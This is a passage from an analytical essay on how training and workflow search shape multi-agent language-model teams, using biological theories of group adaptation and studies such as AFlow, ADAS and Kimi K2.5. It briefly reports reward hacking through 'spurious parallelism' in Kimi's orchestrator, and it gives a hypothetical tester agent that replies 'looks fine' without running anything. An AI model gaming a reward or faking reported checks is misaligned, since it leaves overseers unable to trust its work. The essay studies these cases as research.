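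Many training schemes lie between these two, like the mixture of shared and local reward in *Stronger-MAS*. With the numbers in the table and random pairing, helping spreads only if the team's average makes up more than two thirds of each agent's score. Even above that threshold, the members compete with each other, so Gardner and Grafen's proof no longer applies. However, they allow biologists to treat a group as a unit when within-group selection is negligible, since no real species eliminates such selection entirely.

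A typical workflow search eliminates selection among the members of a team. The search returns one set of files, so the tester can't leave more copies of itself by undermining the editor. By this standard, such a team qualifies more clearly as an adapted unit than a beehive does.

### Same members, same score, different roles

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accepted this approach and asked whether clones or repressed competition is the better route. The answer depends on what "no scope for selection" means. If it refers only to genes actually present, clones are the better case. If it covers any gene that might be present, the links hold exactly when all members of each group have equal fitness. Being clones does not guarantee equal fitness, since some members of a clonal group might receive more help than others.

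The broader definition seems more useful for AI teams, because developers keep changing the members. Avalon-M1 satisfies both definitions, since its agents share their weights and all get the same credit. But if the outer process scores a team's identical agents separately, it has no differences to select among until somebody gives the agents different prompts, and then they start to compete.

Okasha and Paternotte also show that the links can hold "for the wrong reason". The members of a clonal group of aphids may do equally well only because they are alike, without interacting at all, and Williams would not have called that group adaptation. To tell the cases apart, they imagine introducing a genetic difference within the group and then fitting

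w_ij = β₁p_ij + β₂p_i + e_ij,

where β₁ measures the effect of an individual's own gene on its success, β₂ measures the effect of the group's average, and e_ij is what the other terms leave unexplained. If β₁ is not zero, the members had merely been having the same luck separately. The same experiment is easy to run on a team. Give one agent a worse prompt and see whether only its own score drops or everyone's does.

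Specialized roles are weaker evidence of a team-level aim than they look. Gardner and Grafen argue that a caste of sterile workers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism, since even sterile workers can be in conflict over the colony's ratio of males to females. Their model did not cover selection on colonies with a breeding queen and non-breeding workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the theory to such colonies. Because only the queen reproduces, all selection is between colonies, and all six links hold if her genes alone determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes also matter, one of the links is guaranteed to have real content only when the workers are related to the queen. The new model leaves out sex differences, so it does not address the conflict over sex ratios.

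The parallel with a searched team is fairly close. The workflow search by Cadet and colleagues copied and edited two files, and it did not copy the roles described in those files separately. The condition depends on what gets copied, so a team with an elaborate division of labour could still fail it if its developers replaced each specialist according to a separate score.

### When talk of goals is earned

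A unit can be adapted without having a goal. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha examines when biologists are justified in describing an evolved organism as an agent with goals. His main requirement, which he restates in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke fails this requirement in part. Most of its behaviour helps it survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which is what the parasite needs.

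The philosopher Robert Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, reports that Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms. Wilson finds this requirement less decisive than Okasha does, because people whose motives often conflict still count as agents, so unity must come in degrees. That seems right, and teams produced by search are probably only partly unified. A workflow search selects prompts and message routes for the team's score, but the language models in the team already have habits from training on other metrics. If a developer trained the writer to please human raters, it may put effort into charming explanations that don't help close reports.

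Even perfect unity would justify only a limited kind of talk about a team's goals. A biologist can say that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead, but this describes the habit's evolved function. As Okasha puts it, the bee "does not really want anything" and is obeying hormonal impulses. Portia spiders are more deceptive because they seem to plan their routes, making long detours to reach prey and even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments found that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view.

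Okasha thinks that what real goal-directed processes most plausibly share is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. The system might compare that state with its actual situation and act to reduce the difference. He also discusses a behavioural criterion from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it was acting from habit.

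### Executing adaptations

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explain why people so readily assume that animals strive for fitness. Evolution and the brain's goal-seeking mechanisms both involve feedback, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. They say that some mental mechanisms do regulate behaviour to bring about a state that the animal represents internally. But that state need not be high fitness, and evolved behaviour promotes fitness today only as far as present conditions resemble past ones.

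In a later chapter they wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the phrase in a 2007 essay, whose book version is on Read the Sequences. In his example, a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to scarce calories and now leads people to cheap chocolate, although nobody eating it is considering what would have maximized their ancestors' fitness.

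One reader objected that this is like saying the chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions and therefore doesn't maximize anything. In the reader's view, organisms maximize by executing adaptations, so the two descriptions don't compete. Both descriptions do apply to Deep Blue, because its instructions evaluate positions and choose moves based on the result. But taste buds contain no comparable evaluation of fitness, which is why they still favour sugar when sugar does harm.

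The same point applies to groups. Suppose the outer process selects on team totals and produces two agents that help each other and together close 16 reports a day. Then the bug reports change, so that an agent that checks another's fixes still closes two fewer reports itself, but the checking no longer adds any closures. Two agents that help out of habit now close eight reports, while two that kept to their own queues would close 12. All of Gardner and Grafen's conditions held during selection, yet the team keeps helping. It would stop only if something in the team tracked closures, or something closely tied to them, and changed the agents' behaviour accordingly.

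### Where the analogy breaks

People choose the metric for a team and can change it when they dislike the results, whereas nobody chose fitness as a target for deer. Boudry and Friederich emphasize this difference in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection among AI systems would make them selfish and hungry for power. They grant that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection: variants differ, some do better, and their features carry over. But evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they think AI development is less so mainly because intelligent agents with foresight direct it. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility, so even intense competition need not produce aggressive animals. But they agree that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision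 would be a grave danger.

The comparison with breeding is only partly reassuring about workflow search. A breeder can reject a dog that bites, but a search program measures only the share of reports closed. Unless a person reads the prompt and objects, the program will keep an editor that writes off every bug the tester can't reproduce. So somebody chose the search's target with foresight, but the choice among candidates can be as blind as natural selection.

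Mutations arise without regard to what the animal needs, but a language model that proposes new variants of a team can read what went wrong and guess at a remedy. It can change the tester's format and the editor's prompt in a single edit, which removes the obstacle that Gardner and Grafen's groups faced. It can also write "raise the share of reports closed" into all three prompts, giving the agents information about what the team is being selected for, which a deer doesn't have.

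## What do training and workflow search leave behind in a team?

A team can act on its metric only if information about that metric reaches the agents, through their weights or through what they read while they work. Gradient training and workflow search both use a score, but in different ways, and they leave different things in the team.

### The score in gradient training

Suppose the software company trains the weights of its writer, tester and editor on old bug reports. With the simplest policy-gradient method, each run of the team changes the weights of agent i like this:

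θ_i ← θ_i + η (R − b) Σ_t ∇ log π_i(a_{i,t} | o_{i,t})

Here θ_i is the agent's weights, and o_{i,t} is everything the agent has read by step t, such as instructions, messages and tool results. The action it took next is a_{i,t}, and π_i gives the probability of that action under the current weights. Shifting the weights along the gradient ∇ log π_i makes the action more likely, and η is a small step size. The return R is the score of the whole team's run, so it is the same for all three agents. The baseline b is usually the average return of similar runs.

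R only scales the update, determining how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The policy's input is o_{i,t}, which need not include R, so after training the agent can do everything it has learned without anyone computing R. Developers can still put the score into o_{i,t}, for example by showing the editor the closure rate every morning. The weights may also encode a guess about what the grader rewards, if acting on such guesses raised the return, but the update rule doesn't require this.

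Suppose the team attempts one bug report four times, with returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The baseline b is the mean, 0.5, so the multiplier R − b is +0.5 for the two successes and −0.5 for the two failures. Every action in a successful run gets the same +0.5. If the writer found the bug while the tester replied "looks fine" without running anything, training reinforces both actions.

The other runs determine whether the tester's idleness becomes a habit. Suppose the tester currently idles half the time and the step size is 1. The table shows how much each run changes the log-odds of idling in two possible batches.

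| Run | Return | R − b | Tester, batch A | Change | Tester, batch B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | idles | +0.25 | idles | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | idles | −0.25 | works | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | works | +0.25 | works | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | works | −0.25 | idles | +0.25 |

In batch A the changes cancel. In batch B the tester happened to idle in both successes and work in both failures, so after one update it would idle 73% of the time. Real step sizes are much smaller, and over thousands of runs such coincidences mostly cancel out. If testing catches bad fixes, training will eventually favor working over idling. But if the tester makes little difference to the result, the signal is weak compared with the noise, and idling can persist or even become more common by chance. Once all four runs succeed, every multiplier is zero, so the update does not change an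 idle tester.

When training ends, the developers keep the weights, along with the prompts, tools and message routes that the agents used. They don't need the reward code or the recorded runs to operate the team. Many methods also train a critic, a second network that predicts the return and supplies the baseline, and the finished team can run without it too. A developer who ships only the actor therefore breaks up the actor-critic pair that Jørgensen and colleagues used as an example of a collective agent, although the actor keeps the behavior it learned from the critic's ratings.

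### Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the AI company Moonshot, describes a large team of language models trained in roughly this way. In its Agent Swarm, an orchestrator divides a task and creates subagents to work on the parts in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) found no other public industrial system in its collection whose developer explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reported swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

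Only the orchestrator learned. Moonshot ran the subagents on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training and treated their outputs as observations, much like results from a search engine. It did this to avoid unstable training and because, as with the idle tester, whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. Moonshot's update resembles the rule above. The model produces several responses to each problem, and the update for each token (a word or piece of a word) scales with the response's reward minus the group's average reward. The probabilities in the formula depend only on the problem and the preceding tokens.

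The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result. Moonshot added r_parallel, which rewards creating subagents, because an orchestrator can end up doing everything itself. The report calls this "serial collapse". But r_parallel also encourages the orchestrator to create many subagents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot classes this "spurious parallelism" as reward hacking and added r_finish, which rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, to prevent it. Over the course of training, Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the result counted.

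The orchestrator may therefore have learned its habit of delegating under a metric that no longer applied by the end of training. Once the bonus was gone, training would have discouraged the habit only if delegating led to worse results. Someone who inferred the orchestrator's aims from the final metric alone would miss part of what shaped it.

Moonshot also limited how long each run could take, using a count of critical steps:

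critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

The critical-step count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and they take 4, 6 and 20 steps, the stage has a count of 21. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents reduces the count to 11, while adding ten subagents with trivial jobs doesn't change it. Moonshot chose training tasks that were hard to finish within the limits one step at a time, so dividing them well tended to help. The prompts never included an instruction to work in parallel.

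During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On broad searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. F1 combines the share of the swarm's items that were right with the share of the right items it found. These results could come from an orchestrator that predicts which division of work will do best, or from one that has learned good rules for dividing work.

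*Kimi K2.5* also describes a habit that clearly persisted after the condition that produced it was removed, although in single models rather than teams. Moonshot found that models trained under strict length limits often kept cutting their reasoning short when they had more room, even on problems where longer reasoning would have helped. To fix this, Moonshot alternated between training with and without the limit, which shortened an earlier model's outputs by 25 to 30% with little effect on performance.

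Other developers do the reverse and train the subagents while the main agent stays frozen. In one example from the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a search subagent earns a reward of 1 if the frozen agent answers correctly after reading the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. The frozen agent helps grade the subagent during training, then works with it in the finished team. That team doesn't include the answer key used for grading, but its search subagent is adapted to that particular main agent.

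### How AFlow and ADAS search

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptFlow*, write the goal of workflow search as

W* = arg max E_{T∼P(T)}[J(W, T)],

where J(W, T) is the score of workflow W on a task T drawn from a distribution P(T). Compared with AFlow's formula, this one makes explicit that the score is an average over tasks. Nobody can compute that average for all the bug reports that customers will ever send, so the search uses a sample, such as the company's 500 old ones.

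Zhu and colleagues also compare the two kinds of outer process. Gradient training uses a list of numbers to adjust the weights, whereas in their search a language model reads how a workflow performed and writes a suggestion, such as adding a step in which the team reflects on its answer. They call this suggestion a textual gradient, though it is closer to advice than to a derivative.

AFlow starts from a blank template, a single call to a language model without any special prompt. It sets aside 20% of the tasks for the search, runs the template on them five times, and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most between runs. Each round then has four steps:

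1. **Selection.** The program draws a workflow to build on from the best scorers so far and the blank template, which always stays in the draw so that the search can start afresh.
2. **Expansion.** A language model reads that workflow's code and prompts, a list of earlier edits to it and whether each one helped, and logs that set the team's answers beside the correct ones. It then makes one change.
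3. **Evaluation.** The new workflow attempts the tasks five times, and the program records the mean score and how much it varied.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds the result to the parent's history, where the language model will find it if the search returns to that branch.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores stop improving. Zhang and colleagues trace one search on school-level maths problems. The search added a ready-made component in each of rounds 2 and 3, and improved a prompt in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5, the model added a reviewer that altered answers without any further reasoning, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it added a step to rephrase each problem, but the rephrasing focused too much on discounts, and accuracy fell again.

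Slightly earlier, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), usually known as ADAS, described a separate search program that keeps an archive of designs and their scores. The archive can start with well-known designs made by people. A language model called the "meta agent" reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a program. It then reviews its work twice, checking that the idea is new and that the code is sound. If the program crashes during scoring, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The design then joins the archive with its score, even if the score is poor.

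Weak designs stay in the archive because they may contain useful parts. In a search on visual puzzles, the best design used several kinds of feedback on its draft answers, including comments from simulated experts. Hu and colleagues traced its parts to ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when first introduced. AFlow mostly makes one change at a time to one parent, whereas ADAS writes a whole new program using descriptions of many earlier ones.

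*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes ADAS and similar methods as a loop that chooses part of the archive to show the meta agent, samples a new design, evaluates it, and adds the design and its score to the archive. The search needs both the design and the score, but only the design is a program that a company can run.

### The proposer is an agent

Unlike blind mutation, the proposer, the language model that writes new designs, has a goal. In Hu and colleagues' prompt, the meta agent's stated goal is to "maximize the specified performance metrics" by proposing interesting new designs. They point out that the meta agent is itself an agent, so a further search could in principle improve it too.

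Such a search therefore includes an agent instructed to raise the metric, and that agent belongs to the outer process. If the software company switched its metric from the number of reports closed to the number of customers satisfied, the proposer would read the new scores and probably suggest different edits in the next round, but the teams already built would keep working as before.

The proposer and the team can run on the same model. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose workflows and, in some tests, to run the finished ones. It read score histories when proposing workflows, but as a member of the team it read a programming problem and an instruction to write a function. So the same model can work towards the metric as proposer and have no information about it as a team member.

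*HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) splits the proposer's job among several agents. It leaves the language models unchanged and rewrites only their harnesses, meaning the code, prompts, tools and control flow around each model. Each agent in the team has its own optimizer, a coding agent that can read and edit only that agent's harness. After a batch of failed tasks, the optimizers for the last layer of the team read the feedback from the environment, revise their harnesses and send requests to the layer before. The optimizers there revise their own harnesses in response and send requests to the layer before them, and so on. An optimizer near the start of the chain never reads the team's result and works to satisfy requests from the layer after it. An outer program scores the whole team after every batch and keeps the best version.

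A proposer that reads the scores doesn't necessarily make good use of them. *BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier searches, including ADAS and AFlow, struggle to learn from past results and often do no better than random sampling. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ADAS's designs averaged 67.2% across six benchmarks, below the 72.8% from asking the same model once. Zhang and colleagues built a rival method, and ADAS and AFlow both used proposers from 2024, which were much weaker than current models. Still, having a goal-directed agent in the loop doesn't guarantee that the search will find good designs.

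The proposer also brings its own ideas about what a good team looks like. BayesFlow expresses this as a formula for how often a workflow s should come up:

q(s) ∝ p(s) exp(R(s))

Here p(s) is how likely the proposer is to write s without any feedback, and R(s) is the accuracy of s, between 0 and 1. Since exp(R) ranges only from 1 to about 2.7, a perfect workflow gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a useless one that the proposer is equally likely to write. BayesFlow returns the highest-scoring workflow it has tried, so accuracy matters more in the final choice, but that choice is limited to workflows the proposer wrote.

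This makes it harder to tell which features of a winning team come from selection. Zhang and colleagues report that AFlow arrived at ensembles, in which a team produces several answers and combines them, even without a ready-made component for this. They see this as a sign that AFlow can design workflows independently. But their prompt to the proposer already recommended ensembles by name and explained how they work. The scores may still have helped keep the ensemble in the workflow.

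### What the company deploys

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes running AFlow for 20 rounds at a cost of about 44 dollars. This produced a Python script with a set of prompts, which told a model to draft an answer, refine it and then check the essential tools.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a team's reusable template, the structure the team uses on a particular run, and the record of that run. For the bug-report team, the template is the set of prompts, roles and rules. On one difficult report, the structure might be writer, tester, writer again, tester again, editor, and the record would contain the messages they exchanged. The grader scores the runs, and the search uses those scores to change the template. The paper lists a template's contents as steps,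 connections, settings such as prompts and choices of model, a rule for what runs next, and any changes the team may make to its own structure. The settings can include those of a verifier that checks the work, but the list does not include the score the template earned during the search.

The winning AFlow prompts for maths and Python problems fit this description, since they never mention accuracy or a benchmark, but they do reflect how answers were graded. The maths prompts tell the model to put its final answer in a box, as the benchmark requires. The Python workflow writes three solutions, picks one, runs it against an example test and sends it for repair if it fails. For one benchmark, that example was the first of each problem's own test cases. The team can therefore use a small part of the grader at run time and do a limited search among its own drafts, but it doesn't have the pass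 rate that the outer process was raising.

Some parts of a winning workflow may do nothing for the score. One of the maths prompts includes a request for "a brief explanation of the significance of the result", which seems unlikely to make the answer more accurate. Because the search scores a workflow as a whole, a useless instruction can stay in with the useful ones, much as the idle tester shares the credit for a good fix. To find out which instructions matter, a developer has to remove them one at a time and rerun the workflow.

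The designs that a search normally throws away can also help answer this question. Across the 28,568 workflows that Cadet and colleagues saved, those in which agents added to a shared document scored 13.5 percentage points higher than those in which they debated. Workflows with more specific prompts that passed along the right context scored 11.8 points higher. These comparisons come from within searches that a proposer was steering, so they are weaker evidence than randomized experiments, but the differences held up on searches that hadn't been used to find them. The results suggest that much of what selection preserves is ordinary, such as clear instructions and a shared place to keep notes.

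### The winner's luck

Part of a winning team's score may not reflect anything about the team at all. Suppose a search tries 20 designs that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores every design on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 8.5 points, above the true accuracy. The winner will therefore appear to be right about 78.5% of the time, even though it is no better than the other 19.

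Smaller samples inflate the best score more. If each of the 20 designs attempted only 20 tasks, as in the searches by Cadet and colleagues, the best score would be about 18 points too high on average.

In a real search the designs' errors are correlated, because every design attempts the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises all their scores. If the errors of any two designs have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's advantage over the average is multiplied by √0.5, falling from 8.5 points to about 6. The inflation from easy tasks is separate from the effect of picking the winner, since it raises every design's score. Running each design five times, as AFlow does, averages out some of the randomness in the models' answers, but it can't correct for a design that happens to suit the sampled tasks.

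Designs usually do differ in quality, and then the winner's lead is partly real. If true accuracies vary between designs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the random errors are 4.6 points as before, the real share of the lead is about

5² / (5² + 4.6²) ≈ 0.54.

The winning design would score about 12.7 points above the average design, and would probably keep roughly 7 of those points on new tasks of the same kind.

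Researchers can remove this inflation from their published figures by scoring the winner on separate tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues also had a separate set of 60 puzzles, but they used accuracy on that set to pick the three designs they tested on other models, so the original scores of those three are probably a little too high. The search itself still has to rely on the noisy scores. ADAS's meta agent drew its lessons from an archive of results on just 20 puzzles, and a capable proposer can think of a convincing explanation for a difference that was only luck.

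The same arithmetic applies to the winning bug-report team's score of 81%. If all 200 designs would close 76% of reports in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best one would score about 81% on 500 reports. In that case, the editor's rule about bugs the tester can't reproduce might not have helped at all.

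## What do searched teams do when the tasks change?

Testing a winning team on new tasks of the same kind shows how much of its score was luck, while testing it on different kinds of tasks shows how much it relied on the conditions of the search. A team may fail on the different tasks out of habit or because it lacks the skill to do better.

### Six kinds of question

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies teams optimized on one kind of question and tested on five others. The teams came from two search methods, AFlow and AgentDropout. AgentDropout starts with a densely connected team and removes the agents and message routes that seem to matter least. Its roles come from a separate program, AgentInit, which has language models propose candidate agents and then picks a team for relevance and variety, without measuring accuracy.

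Every agent ran on GPT-oss-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each AgentDropout search had only 60 example questions, and each AFlow search had only 100. After each search, So and colleagues froze the teams and tested them on all six kinds of question. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

The legal questions ask which ruling a cited case stands for, and the detective questions ask who committed a crime. Multi-hop questions require facts from several long documents. There are also university-level science questions, maths problems based on theorems, and true/false questions that depend on several everyday facts. The table gives the percentage of questions each AgentDropout team answered correctly, with its score on its own kind of question in bold.

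| Team optimized on | Legal | Detective | Multi-hop | Science | Maths | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | **63.5** | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective | 53.4 | **47.9** | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Multi-hop | 63.2 | 49.0 | **58.4** | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | **38.9** | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Maths | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | **63.8** | 75.1 |
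| True/false | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | **72.5** |

The legal team falls from 63.5% on legal questions to an average of 55.8% on the other five kinds, mostly because those tests are harder. The five specialist teams average 56.3% on the same questions, only half a point more than the legal team. So and colleagues give the legal team's drop as an example of "topological overfitting", meaning that a team's roles and connections fit one domain too closely, but the multi-hop team beats the specialists on four of the five kinds of question it wasn't optimized for.

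The true/false team's accuracy does collapse, from 72.5% on true/false questions to 0.6% on legal ones, far worse than picking options at random. The agent that writes up its answer is told to output only true/false or yes/no, which is never the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The detective team's answer writer must instead list option letters, which probably explains that team's 19.5% on true/false questions. When So and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the true/false team again collapsed, to 9.0% on legal questions and 0.1% on science.

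AFlow's true/false workflow did less badly, falling from 73.8% on its own questions to 38.2% on legal ones. The prompt that So and colleagues print for it tells the model to answer "with only one word". The prompt they print for AFlow's legal workflow is only "Solve it.", the same prompt the search started with. The legal workflow is a single model with that instruction, and it scores higher on science questions (40.8%) than the workflow AFlow found by searching on science (33.0%).

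Some of the printed prompts contain stranger leftovers from the search. In AFlow's multi-hop workflow, a checking step includes an instruction to replace any numeric answer with "the name of the highest mountain mentioned in the context". One of the 100 example questions was presumably about a mountain. The multi-hop workflows still got 62.0% of maths problems right, so the models can't have followed this instruction very often.

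Searching with more examples of the same kind of task didn't reliably help. Raising AgentDropout's sample from 60 to 200 questions changed the teams' average scores on other kinds of task by between −4.3 and +1.2 points. Mixing all six kinds in one search worked better with GPT-oss-20B, producing teams that came close to the specialists or beat them on most kinds. But with Qwen3, AgentDropout's mixed team scored under 15% on four of the six.

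### Right answers without the designed teamwork

A team can answer new questions accurately even when the intended collaboration between its agents has broken down, which So and colleagues call "illusory coordination". In one of their examples, the legal team answers a science question correctly despite several errors by its agents, because the underlying model can solve the problem by itself.

They measure collaboration in two ways. Both use an encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Role alignment for agent i is

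R_i = S_role,i × (1 − S_others,i),

where S_role,i is the similarity between the agent's role description and its output, and S_others,i is the average similarity between its output and those of its teammates. If an agent's output has a similarity of 0.5 to its role and 0.6 to its teammates' outputs, its role alignment is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the agents mostly repeat each other and the second figure rises to 0.9, role alignment drops to 0.05.

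Connection significance is about the messages that an agent receives:

O_i = Σ_ℓ α_{i,ℓ} s_{i,ℓ}

The weight α_{i,ℓ} is larger when the agent's output resembles message ℓ more than it resembles the question, the agent's role or other messages. The factor s_{i,ℓ} is +1 if a judge model classifies the message as one that could help the agent with its role, and −1 if not. A negative total suggests that the agent receives mostly unhelpful messages.

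When the legal team is given science tasks, its role alignment drops to 22% of its value on legal tasks. Its connection significance changes from positive to negative and roughly doubles in magnitude. Yet the team answers 41.8% of science questions correctly, more than the science team's 38.9%.

By contrast, the true/false team scores slightly higher on both measures for legal questions than for its own true/false questions. By these measures, its agents keep to their roles and send each other useful messages on legal questions, but their answers are almost always wrong.

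Neither measure correlates strongly with accuracy. Across the six kinds of question, the correlation ranges from −0.10 to 0.11 for role alignment and from −0.08 to 0.12 for connection significance. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in accuracy. This could mean that the designed teamwork rarely matters, or that the measures don't capture it well.

The measures may be unreliable. An agent whose role description is about law will produce text that looks less like that description when the question is about physics, even if it does its job perfectly. Connection significance also doesn't separate well the messages an agent used from those it ignored. Suppose an agent receives one message, and its output has a similarity of 0.3 to its role and 0.5 to the question. The message's weight is 0.43 if the output has a similarity of 0.8 to the message, and still 0.25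 if the output has nothing in common with it. The judge model isn't given what the agent did with the message, so an ignored message can count as a useful connection.

The transcripts offer some independent support. A larger model sorted the problems in 100 of them into standard types of team failure, and about 59% of these problems concerned roles or connections. In one transcript, the agent assigned to check an answer ignored the earlier work and solved the task from scratch.

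So and colleagues also combined parts of different AgentDropout teams. They kept a team's roles but gave it message routes from teams optimized on other questions, then kept its routes and gave it other teams' roles. Borrowed routes lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 13.0 for borrowed roles. The effect of borrowed routes varied by task. They lowered accuracy most on multi-hop questions, by 5.4 points, but raised it by 2.8 points on detective questions.

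The true/false team's roles probably account for much of the 13-point average drop. On legal questions, foreign roles reduce accuracy from 63.5% to 48.3%. The five complete foreign teams in the table average 48.2% on those questions, but 60.2% without the true/false team. A single rule about the form of the answer can therefore look like a general dependence on specialized roles.

AgentInit wrote the true/false rule and chose the roles without measuring accuracy. The search tuned only the message routes for performance, and replacing those routes made little difference. So the rule is certainly a habit, but not strictly a selected heuristic. AFlow's one-word prompt is a better example of a selected heuristic, because AFlow kept it for its score.

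### One agent in every role

If connections between agents matter so little, one agent might be able to do the whole team's work. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests this on workflows from AFlow and from OneFlow, the paper's own search method, which also takes running costs into account. A single agent carries out each workflow in one long conversation. At each step, a program adds the next role's instructions, and the same model replies with the whole conversation so far as context.

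The table gives the results with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The first two benchmarks test programming, the next two test maths, and the last two test reading and question answering.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
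| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

On average, the single agent loses 1.2 points with AFlow's workflows and gains 0.4 with OneFlow's. It also usually costs less, because the model can reuse its computations on the earlier conversation. For AFlow's HotpotQA workflow, the estimated cost falls from $1.44 to $0.53. That workflow is also the main exception to the small changes in accuracy, with its score falling from 72.1 to 68.4. HotpotQA consists of multi-hop questions, for which So and colleagues found that connections mattered most.

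The paper also proves that one agent can reproduce a team's behaviour exactly under certain conditions. All the agents must run on the same model, tools must always return the same result for the same input, and the choice of the next step must depend only on the visible conversation and tool results. The model must also pick its words deterministically, or use the same random numbers for the single agent as for the team. The proof assumes that each agent in the team sees the whole conversation. In practice agents often see only part of it, so the near-equal scores are an experimental finding and don't follow from the proof.

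The searched procedure still helps. On DROP, a single agent following AFlow's steps scores 81.1, while GPT-4o mini scores 66.2 when asked each question just once. On these benchmarks, the steps seldom require separate agents.

### Security gains that didn't transfer

A search can fit its tasks far more narrowly than a rule about answer formats does. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for writing secure code. In SecRepoBench, one of their benchmarks, an agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. The result has to pass the project's tests and withstand a known attack that the agent doesn't see.

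Yu and colleagues divided 90 of these tasks into three sets of 30. The search used the first set. The second contained new tasks with the same families of crash, and the third contained families absent from the search set. They compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has a coding agent rewrite its own code and keeps promising variants, and Meta-Harness, which repeatedly summarizes the results so far and rewrites the whole harness.

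The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the original harness's security, and how much of that gain remained on unfamiliar crashes. The last column gives the share that remained on BaxBench, where the agent writes complete web backends.

| Method | Gain on search tasks | Gain on unfamiliar tasks | Share kept | Share kept on BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 34% |
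| Meta-Harness | 16.6 | 3.3 | 20% | 25% |
| Harmony Harness | 36.6 | 20.0 | 55% | 50% |

Each set has 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points. The difference between keeping 0% and keeping 20% is therefore a single task, although each figure averages three runs. Harmony Harness's 20-point gain amounts to six tasks, which is more convincing, but the researchers were testing their own method against its rivals.

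Some of the lost gains were probably due to luck in the winner's score. If ten harnesses all had a true security score of about 57% and their errors on 30 tasks were independent, the top scorer would appear about 14 points better than it was. A 20-point gain could therefore shrink a great deal on new tasks even if the harness had no narrow habits.

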